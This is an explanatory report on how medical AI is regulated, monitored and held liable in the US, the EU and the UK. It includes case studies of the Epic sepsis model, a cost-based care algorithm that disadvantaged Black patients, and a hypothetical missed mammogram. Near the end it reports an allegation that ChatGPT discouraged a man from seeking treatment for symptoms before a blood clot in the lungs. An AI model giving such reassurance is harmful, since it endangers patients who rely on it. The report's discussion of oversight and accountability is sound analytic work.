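The consequences of an error can matter more than the software's degree of independence. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would rank as less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own. Advice on adjusting insulin would rank as high risk and advice on a poison ivy rash as low risk, though both are only information. Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah would move from supervised to autonomous action when the pilot enters its second phase, with no change in the software.

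The FDA would judge a product by what it does rather than by how its maker labels it. Urgent advice would be just as directive with "talk to your doctor" added. The agency would consider whole conversations, because a chat may begin with general information and end by steering the patient towards a decision. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

The agency models its testing of such products on how doctors qualify. A company would first put the finished product through something like a board exam. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and resisting users' attempts to push the software beyond its purpose. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, which might involve past patients'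 questions, actors playing patients or a full trial, depending on the risk.

One option in the paper for deciding whether a product performs well enough, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), is to compare it with the "median clinician in practice". This would be a sensible minimum where the alternative is an ordinary clinician or nobody, but too low where patients now see a specialist. The comparison also doesn't account for how mistakes are distributed, since average doctors make different mistakes from one another, while one program may make the same mistake with every similar patient in the country.

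The number of generative products the FDA has authorised depends on the definition. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that it had authorised none. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared a product from the company UpDoc that includes a language model. The model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol governs the medical decisions, which may be why officials do not count it as generative. The FDA has also admitted generative products to a pilot programme in which companies collect data on real patients without prior authorisation.

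### Disagreements over the proposals

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, and this is the most important point of dispute.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues for as long as people use the product. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers, and that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

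Monitoring can reveal problems that no earlier study would have found, but only after the software has exposed patients to them. Relying on monitoring in place of earlier studies is therefore reasonable for errors that staff would notice quickly and could reverse, but dangerous for errors such as a missed cancer that is discovered two years later.

It also depends on the monitoring being compulsory. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposed universal monitoring rules in comments on an earlier consultation, which MedTech Dive also covered, and argued that existing quality regulations were enough. If the FDA relaxed its requirements before sale and industry then defeated new requirements after sale, patients would lose protection at both stages. In an earlier round of this argument, the American College of Radiology took the opposite view and said the agency needed to update its procedures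 for generative AI, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the risk ranking to decide how much evidence a company needs, but not to decide a device's legal class. The Chamber asks for objective criteria, because two companies might otherwise rank the same product differently. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how the ranking relates to the three existing classes.

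The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. The Chamber is right that a tool that prepares someone for an appointment is safer than one that tells them to change their medication today. But the FDA is concerned that patients often cannot recognise a wrong answer, and the British experiment in which chatbots did not help people decide where to seek care supports that concern.

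Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their products. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that the companies are best equipped to evaluate these products. This is true of the underlying model, which a hospital cannot inspect, but less true of performance on a particular ward, because the company may never learn which patients the software was used for or what happened to them. A workable rule would require the company to test each new version and the hospital to report results back to the company.

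### The European Union

In the EU, a medical AI product must satisfy two laws. The Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, which means an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The AI Act treats an AI device as high-risk if it needs such an assessment, so most AI for diagnosis or treatment will be high-risk.

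Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it is failing
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
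- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output. The safeguards must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so software that screens for diabetic eye disease by itself could comply if staff can monitor it, reverse its results and switch it off. The article is more demanding than the US test because it covers the power to intervene as well as access to information. But it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, and awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling doctors they were fully responsible for a diagnosis barely changed their accuracy.

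The two laws are meant to work together, so a notified body can check compliance with both in one assessment, and the company can keep a single set of technical documents. Most serious incidents involving medical devices are reported under device law, while the AI Act adds a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

The oversight requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including software that decides how urgently emergency patients need care, they now start on 2 December 2027. Products already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed to remove medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements and regulate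 their AI through device law instead.

European hospitals therefore rely for now on the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale but has no equivalent of Article 14.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies medical device regulations that date from 2002, and some software that would need review by a notified body in the EU can go on sale after the manufacturer's own declaration. Since June 2025 manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices and report problems. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers on products that are hard to regulate, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules. In England, NHS standards also require both the supplier and the hospital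 to assess the hazards of health software, with a named clinical safety officer in charge.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis alert before anyone had published a large independent test of it. Epic Systems makes the records software for hospitals that treat about half of US patients, and it included the alert in that software. Epic itself reported that the alert's model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

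Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 and found an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of only 0.63. They published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

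At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight people to find one case. If they had reassessed patients every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have assessed 109 for each case.

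Even these figures overstate the alert's usefulness, because doctors had already recognised many of the 843 cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. Nurses who repeatedly find nothing wrong after an alert may respond more slowly to the next one.

Part of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy comes from how people define sepsis and when they say it began. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards but are often unsure while it is developing. Epic's definition relied partly on what doctors had recorded, and its model used antibiotic orders as an input. Such a model can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

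The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that tested this directly. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above others 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture (a test for infection), when a warning would have been most valuable, it was 53%, barely better than chance.

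In 2022 Epic released a new version with a different definition of sepsis and different inputs, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. The Michigan results came from one hospital system and do not show how the new version performs elsewhere, but they do show that a developer's accuracy figure can mislead a hospital buying the software even when the figure is calculated honestly.

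### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

A model can also be accurate and still do harm, if it predicts the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in Science on commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with long-term illness. They used records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital.

The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

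The software did not use race. But Black patients had cost about $1,800 less a year to treat than White patients with the same number of conditions, because they faced more obstacles to getting care and had reason to trust the health system less. The software therefore correctly predicted that they would cost less, and the programme treated them as if they were less ill.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the cost predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for White ones. The researchers found it by comparing how ill patients with the same score were. They calculated that choosing patients by illness would have raised the share of Black patients among those the programme automatically selected from 18% to 47%. When they and the software's maker changed the model to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

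Hospitals can run the same check on other models. They need to know what outcome the developer trained the model to predict, choose a separate measure of what patients need, and compare that measure between groups at the same score.

### Local tests and silent trials

Before using a model, a hospital can run it on past records to see whether the claimed accuracy holds for its own patients. Even a small test can reveal a serious failure. At Michigan's rates, 1,000 hospital stays would include about 66 patients with sepsis, and the Epic model would have flagged about 22 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 23% to 45%, so the hospital could conclude that the model missed most cases. Michigan had 1,000 admissions in little more than a week, although someone would have had to review the records to decide who had sepsis.

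In a silent trial, the hospital runs the software on current patients and stores the results without showing them to the staff who provide care. Live records are less tidy than past ones, so the trial can reveal problems that a test on past records might miss, such as a blood result that arrives too late for the model to use, a ward that records weight in different units, or software that would send 40 alerts a night. A silent trial in the NHS led researchers to reset the threshold of Google's mammography software.

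A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians will ignore the alerts, follow them too readily or treat patients sooner. To find out, the hospital has to let clinicians see the alerts, preferably in a few wards at a time so that it can compare those wards with the rest.

### Drift

A model that passes these tests can still drift when medical practice changes, as well as when patients or scanners do. If a model has learned to treat an order for a lactate test, often used in suspected sepsis, as a sign of danger, and the hospital starts giving the test to everyone in the emergency department, the model may raise alerts for people with sprained ankles. New laboratory methods and record systems can have similar effects without anyone thinking of them as changes to the AI.

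The Covid-19 pandemic increased the number of alerts from Epic's sepsis model within weeks. A study of 24 US hospitals compared the three weeks before and after each hospital's first Covid patients. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, although the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. Covid causes fever and fast breathing, as sepsis does, so some of the alerts may have identified patients who were seriously ill. But nurses had many more alerts to answer when they were already under pressure from the pandemic. The University of Michigan's hospital turned its alert off in April 2020.

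Language models add another source of drift, because the company that supplies the underlying model can update it without the hospital or the device maker changing anything. The FDA asks in its discussion paper how device makers should detect such updates. Innolitics proposes rerunning a fixed set of test cases every night. This costs little and would catch an abrupt change in the model, but not a change in the patients, since the test cases stay the same.

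### Monitoring and stopping rules

The quickest signs of drift are changes in a model's inputs and outputs, such as more missing blood results or twice as many alerts. A hospital can check these daily, but they do not show whether the outputs are correct. Measuring accuracy takes longer, at least six months for a model that predicts death within six months.

Successful treatment can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert is counted as a false alarm. Retraining the model on such records would teach it to stop issuing alerts for similar patients, even though they benefit from early treatment. Clinicians can partly correct for this by reviewing a sample of alerts and judging whether each one was reasonable at the time.

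The size of that sample determines how soon a hospital will notice a problem. Suppose software produces 10,000 outputs a month and its error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, adding about 200 errors a month. Reviewers check 100 outputs a month and raise the alarm if they find six or more errors, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the error rate were still 2%. They would have about a 21% chance of noticing the change in any month, and would take nearly five months on average. If they checked 500 outputs and raised the alarm at 18 or more errors, the monthly chance would be about 70%.

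This delay is a strong reason not to let monitoring replace testing before launch. It is also a reason for the hospital to agree on a limit in advance, because staff who have got used to a system can find an innocent explanation for each bad month, and managers who bought it may be reluctant to admit a failure.

A stopping rule of this kind also needs someone on every shift with the authority to apply it, and staff who can work without the software. Gaube and colleagues describe a layer of "compliance oversight" in which, for example, a hospital's compliance officer orders a model to be retrained after reviewing patient reports. That way, neither the clinicians who depend on the tool nor the technicians who maintain it make the decision. The limit should account for what patients lose when the software is off, because shutting down a useful system after every chance cluster of errors would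 also do harm.

### Whether hospitals keep watch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil concludes from the review that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", but does not identify the review, which makes the finding hard to check.

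That conclusion goes further than the finding. A paper about how a team built and introduced a model may leave out the committee that reviews it every month, or may have been published before there was anything to report. Twelve studies is also a very small sample, and even if it were random, as many as a fifth of all such studies might describe a formal arrangement.

In a 2023 national survey, published by Nong and colleagues in Health Affairs, 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models. Of these, 61% said they had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked for bias. The survey does not establish that hospitals kept monitoring their models after launch, because a hospital could truthfully answer yes after a single test beforehand. Hospitals that have a monitoring policy may also not follow it.

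Researchers could settle the question by asking each hospital who is responsible for a particular system, when that person last reviewed its errors, and what the hospital changed as a result.

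## Who answers for harm and what patients must be told

Approval and monitoring cannot prevent every error, so AI that passed every check will still harm some patients. They may want an explanation, compensation or both, but it is often unclear whom they can hold responsible. Judges and legislators developed most of the relevant rules with doctors and physical goods in mind, and courts have decided very few cases about medical AI.

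### A missed cancer

Suppose Maria, who is 58, has a mammogram. The hospital's AI software gives it a low score and marks nothing. A radiologist looks at the images, agrees, and signs a report saying they are normal. Fourteen months later Maria finds a lump. The cancer has reached her lymph nodes, and she needs chemotherapy that earlier treatment would probably have spared her. Another radiologist looks at the old mammogram and sees a small mass.

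Maria could sue the radiologist, the hospital and the software's developer. She would not win just by showing that the AI was wrong.

| Defendant | What Maria must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent radiologist would have acted on the mass, and this would have spared her harm | Competent radiologists also miss cancers |
| Hospital | It is responsible for the radiologist's negligence, or was careless with the software itself | The hospital holds most of the evidence |
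| Developer | The software was defective, and the defect caused her harm | Software can miss a cancer while working as designed |

### The claim against the radiologist

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues a doctor must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and harmed her as a result (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The radiologist clearly owed Maria a duty, because she read Maria's scan. It is harder to establish whether she did what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done. In the United States, a jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the question.

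A missed cancer does not prove negligence. In the years before German breast screening used AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the programme still found only about 70% of cancers. An expert who knows that Maria later had cancer will also find the mass much easier to see.

The AI's low score could help the radiologist a little, as a sign that the mass was hard to spot. But her duty was to read the images herself, so the low score would be a poor defence if she signed the report without looking properly.

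Maria must also show that the delay made a difference. The chemotherapy is fairly good evidence of that, but a shorter life expectancy can be harder to prove. In the British case Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Many US states would compensate him for the lost chance, often with a proportional share of full damages, here about 17%.

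### The claim against the hospital

Employers normally answer for their employees' negligence. If the hospital employs the radiologist and she was negligent, Maria does not have to prove that its managers did anything wrong. However, many US radiologists work for separate practices, which makes it less certain that the hospital is liable for their negligence.

Maria could also argue that the hospital was careless. It might have skipped a local test of the software, ignored signs of drift or given radiologists too many scans to read properly. She would have to link that failure to her case. For example, if the hospital had raised the software's threshold to reduce false alarms, she would need to show that the original threshold would have marked her scan and that the radiologist would have acted on the mark. The software's logs could establish the first point, if the hospital kept them.

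### The claim against the developer

US product liability law lets people sue the maker of a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. US courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but did not decide whether the software was defective.

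Even if the software counts as a product, a single mistake is weak evidence of a defect. Software with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even when it works as its developer described. To show a defective design, Maria would usually need an expert to identify a safer alternative that was practical at the time. A claim that the developer failed to give adequate warnings might be stronger, for example if it knew that the software did badly on dense breast tissue and did not tell hospitals. Makers of medical products generally have to warn the doctor, not the patient, so it would not matter that Maria received no warning.

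FDA authorisation would probably not block her claim. The Supreme Court has barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that passed the agency's strictest review, but it generally allows claims over devices cleared through the 510(k) procedure, which most medical AI uses.

Some developers' contracts also include an indemnification clause, in which the hospital agrees to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues. Such clauses weaken the developer's financial reason to prevent errors, though they do not stop a patient from suing. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association's new liability framework targets these clauses.

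### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive would make the claim against the developer considerably easier. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. If Maria lived in the EU and the new rules covered the software:

- The software would count as a product, whether it ran on the hospital's computers or in the cloud.
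- She would have to prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not carelessness.
- Once she had presented a plausible case, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refused, the court would presume that the software was defective.
- If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court would presume a defect or a causal link that she had shown to be likely.
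- The developer would remain responsible for defects caused by updates under its control.
- The developer could not use a contract to escape liability to her, and the radiologist's own mistake would not reduce what it owed her.

The directive still does not treat every missed cancer as a defect. A court would have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from software known to be imperfect. The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

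Each country's own law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which discusses Romanian practice, notes that responsibility is especially hard to assign when several people contributed to a diagnosis.

### How little case law exists

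Few court decisions show how judges would apply these rules to AI. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, who reviewed the US case law in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024, had to rely on 51 cases about physical injuries involving many kinds of software. Most malpractice claims end in private settlements, and the rest can take years.

The closest precedent involves simpler software, which labelled each test result "normal" or "abnormal" according to fixed rules. Justice Mendheim's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2023) concerns Joshua Sampson, who had heart screening at a clinic in August 2015 and later died. In testimony reproduced by FindLaw, a HeartWise witness said that no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic. The witness added that the clinic's own doctor oversaw its staff and that HeartWise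 did not exercise clinical judgement for patients.

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer could protect itself by requiring a doctor's approval in its contract, even if it knew that doctors rarely had time to check the AI's output. Under the new EU directive, such a contract would not limit the developer's liability to the patient.

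### If the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it

If the software had marked Maria's cancer and the radiologist had dismissed the mark, the claim against the developer would largely disappear. The claim against the radiologist would become stronger, because the hospital's records would show the dismissed warning.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest how damaging this could be. In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for two versions of the case, and Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports those for a third.

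| Version of the case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |

In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Participants therefore judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI disagreed with her, but only slightly more leniently when it agreed.

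Fewer participants blamed the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. In the screening example at the start of the report, only about one in ten of the people flagged had cancer. A radiologist who dismissed a flag at random would be right about nine times out of ten, but only the patients whose cancers she missed would sue. A jury that didn't know about the false alarms could easily conclude that she had ignored a reliable warning.

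A radiologist who fears such a verdict may recall every woman the software flags. Bernstein told Bettelheim that such defensive medicine could increase costs and patients' anxiety. The fear of a verdict would also add to automation bias, because it would give the radiologist a legal reason to agree with the software as well as a psychological one.

Jurors seem to judge a doctor less harshly when she was more closely involved. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up in which 282 people judged the same missed bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care. This fell to 53% when she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The university describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side against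 her, but the difference between 53% and 75% is an increase of about 40%.

The study cannot separate the effect of reading a scan twice from the effect of judging it before seeing the AI's answer. The radiologist also missed the bleed in both versions, so the extra reading reduced the blame without helping the patient. A hospital could adopt double reading mainly for legal protection and wrongly assume it had made care safer.

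In a different experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether doctors would face more liability if they followed unusual treatment advice from AI. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

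| Doctor's decision | American adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 5.31 |

When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, every group rated accepting the advice about the same as rejecting it. This result gives little support to the worry about unusual advice.

The lower rating for a doctor who rejected standard advice is partly ambiguous, because that doctor also departed from normal practice. Even so, the rating was above the scale's midpoint of 4, so most participants probably did not think the decision was clearly unreasonable. In all these studies, people answered alone after reading a short description, whereas a real jury hears experts and lawyers and has to reach a decision together.

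### If no clinician saw the case

If the hospital had let software clear Maria's mammogram without a radiologist, she would have no radiologist to sue. She could argue that the hospital should not have used the software this way, or that the software was defective. But she might receive nothing under US law if regulators had authorised the software for that use, the hospital had monitored it properly, and it had missed no more cancers than its developer had disclosed.

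The maker of LumineticsCore, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, has avoided some of this uncertainty by accepting responsibility for the software's results and carrying malpractice insurance. Sweden and New Zealand compensate many patients for medical injuries of all kinds without requiring them to prove negligence. A similar scheme would suit autonomous AI well, because some errors will happen even when nobody has been careless. It would need another way to press developers to prevent harm, such as requiring higher contributions from those whose products cause more of it.

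General-purpose chatbots raise the same problem even when no hospital is involved. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard users. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

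These allegations are untested. Winters would probably have to show that the advice was defective or careless and that he would otherwise have gone to hospital sooner. Such an error is plausible because ChatGPT's health version often recommended too little urgency in an experiment, but that cannot show what happened in his conversation. OpenAI's disclaimer may help its defence, though a general warning helps less if the chatbot then gives someone specific reassurance about their symptoms.

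### Whether accountability must stay with clinicians

Doctors Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that clinicians must remain accountable however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine. They distinguish identifying a disease from deciding what to do about it, which often has no single correct answer because it depends on which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients also differ from those in clinical trials, so departing from the textbook is often good medicine, and someone must answer for doing so. Parsons and Rodman think that a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

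Their argument is persuasive about Maria's treatment. If she has to choose between more surgery and a higher risk that the cancer will return, she needs someone who understands her priorities and will still be there if the choice turns out badly. The argument is much weaker on whether her mammogram showed a mass, because that question has a factual answer. The claim that responsibility improves decisions also needs more evidence, since full responsibility made little difference in Liu and Wu's experiment.

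Parsons and Rodman add that accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A radiologist who must approve a scan every few seconds does not meet that condition. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

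Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argued that blame "unduly shifts" to the human operator because people assume the operator is in control. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

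US doctors' organisations want companies to take more of the responsibility, as provider groups told the FDA in their comments on generative AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA framework that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties. In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The AMA would also hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors if they required doctors to use the product, and would require AI companies to carry adequate insurance.

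The AMA represents the doctors who would benefit from this protection, but it has a good point about information that they cannot check. Its example, which Bettelheim reports, is AI that gives plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results or an out-of-date diagnosis. Hospitals similarly complain that developers' systems are often too opaque for them to find the flaws.

Protecting doctors from liability could leave patients with nobody to sue. If a law protected Maria's radiologist and a court then found that the software was not defective, Maria would have to pay for the consequences of an error that somebody might have prevented. Any such law should therefore require someone else to compensate the patient in the doctor's place.

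A fairer rule would put the cost on whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. If the mass was obvious and the radiologist did not look, she should answer for it. If the hospital gave her 20 seconds per scan, the hospital should bear most of the responsibility. If the developer concealed a known weakness, the developer should pay. Several of these may be true at once, and courts already divide damages between defendants. The radiologist could still explain the error to Maria herself, because a doctor can be accountable to a patient even when someone else pays the compensation.

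### Licensing and insuring autonomous AI

Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, which would treat autonomous AI more like a doctor, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would allow AI to prescribe drugs if the state permitted it and the FDA had authorised the product. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to a non-human. He does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should have to meet rigorous standards, as doctors do.

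A licence could limit AI to certain tasks, require it to pass tests, and give a named authority the power to suspend it. It might also settle whether states or the FDA should oversee it. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates devices. Executives at Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, regard it as part of the medical practice that states oversee. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. A badly designed state licence could let a company avoid federal review.

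The AMA opposes blurring this boundary. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The comparison with doctors is imperfect. The threat of losing a licence can't make software more careful, as it can a doctor, so the penalties would have to fall on the company. Suspending a program could also close a service across a state overnight, while suspending one doctor affects one practice.

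Compulsory insurance would help ensure that harmed patients get paid. Suppose that software clears a million mammograms a year and misses 600 cancers, the same rate as in the earlier screening example. If 60 of those cases led to payments averaging $500,000, claims would cost $30 million, or $30 per mammogram. A company with a more accurate product should pay lower premiums, which would reward safety. But insurers have little experience to base prices on, and one faulty update could injure thousands of patients at once.

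### Telling patients about AI

Whether Maria had a legal right to know about the software depends on where she lives. A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. A California law in force since January 2025 requires messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written to carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Maria's radiologist would have to disclose the software in Texas, but the California law would not apply, because the software only scored an image and the radiologist wrote the report.

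California's exception is based on the assumption that professional review makes disclosure unnecessary. This is convenient for doctors, who can correct an AI draft and send it without a disclaimer. But if reviewers often miss errors, patients might still want to know that AI wrote the first version.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. It also requires that people be told when high-risk AI helped make a decision about them, but only for uses on a separate list in the Act. That list includes emergency triage but not mammogram-reading software regulated as a medical device.

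Disclosure matters most after something has gone wrong. If nobody tells Maria that software analyzed her mammogram, she will not know that she might have a claim against its developer or that she should ask the hospital to preserve the logs. When a hospital explains an error to a patient, it should say how AI was involved, even if the law did not require it to mention the software beforehand.

### Consent for each tool

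Telling a patient about AI is different from asking permission to use it. Doctors need consent for a mammogram or an operation, but they do not normally ask patients to approve the laboratory machine that counts their blood cells. In the United States, doctors must generally disclose the risks and alternatives that a reasonable patient would consider important or, in some states, those that other doctors would disclose. Few courts have considered whether either standard requires doctors to disclose the use of AI.

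Separate consent for every tool would be impractical in a hospital that uses dozens of them, and patients would soon sign the forms without reading them. A better test is whether AI changes what the patient is agreeing to. Maria might reasonably want a choice if software would replace the radiologist, or if the hospital planned to test an unproven system on her or give her data to a company. She has much less reason to expect a form for software that draws circles on images a radiologist will read anyway. A score that predicts death is a special case, because simply learning the number can cause distress.

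Recording a consultation changes what a patient has agreed to. In a class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in California, patients allege that the group used AI to record their appointments without proper consent. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* uses this case and three others to show how AI strains doctors' duty to inform patients, and argues that AI can leave the right to informed consent "somewhat hollow". MedCity News' *Artificial Intelligence Coverage* reported in November 2026 that several lawsuits had raised similar questions about health systems sharing recorded conversations with outside organisations.

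### Refusing AI or insisting on it

US patients have no general right to a diagnosis made without AI. Maria could refuse the mammogram or go elsewhere, but a hospital would not usually have to offer her a reading without AI. EU data protection law gives people more power over significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions such as explicit consent. This protection would be most relevant if no radiologist had read her scan, but it can still apply when a human is involved. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Whether judges would apply this reasoning to a cancer score is unsettled.

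A hospital should let patients decline AI where it can do so safely, and tell them what they would lose. AI-supported mammogram reading found more cancers in the MASAI trial, so a woman who refused it might have a lower chance of early detection. She might also wait longer if the hospital no longer employs enough radiologists to read every scan twice.

Patients generally cannot insist on AI either, because doctors choose their own tools. Some can pay for it. RadNet, a US chain of imaging centres, has charged women about $40 for an AI review of their mammograms. The charge is hard to justify if the software finds dangerous cancers earlier, because it gives the better test to those who can afford it.

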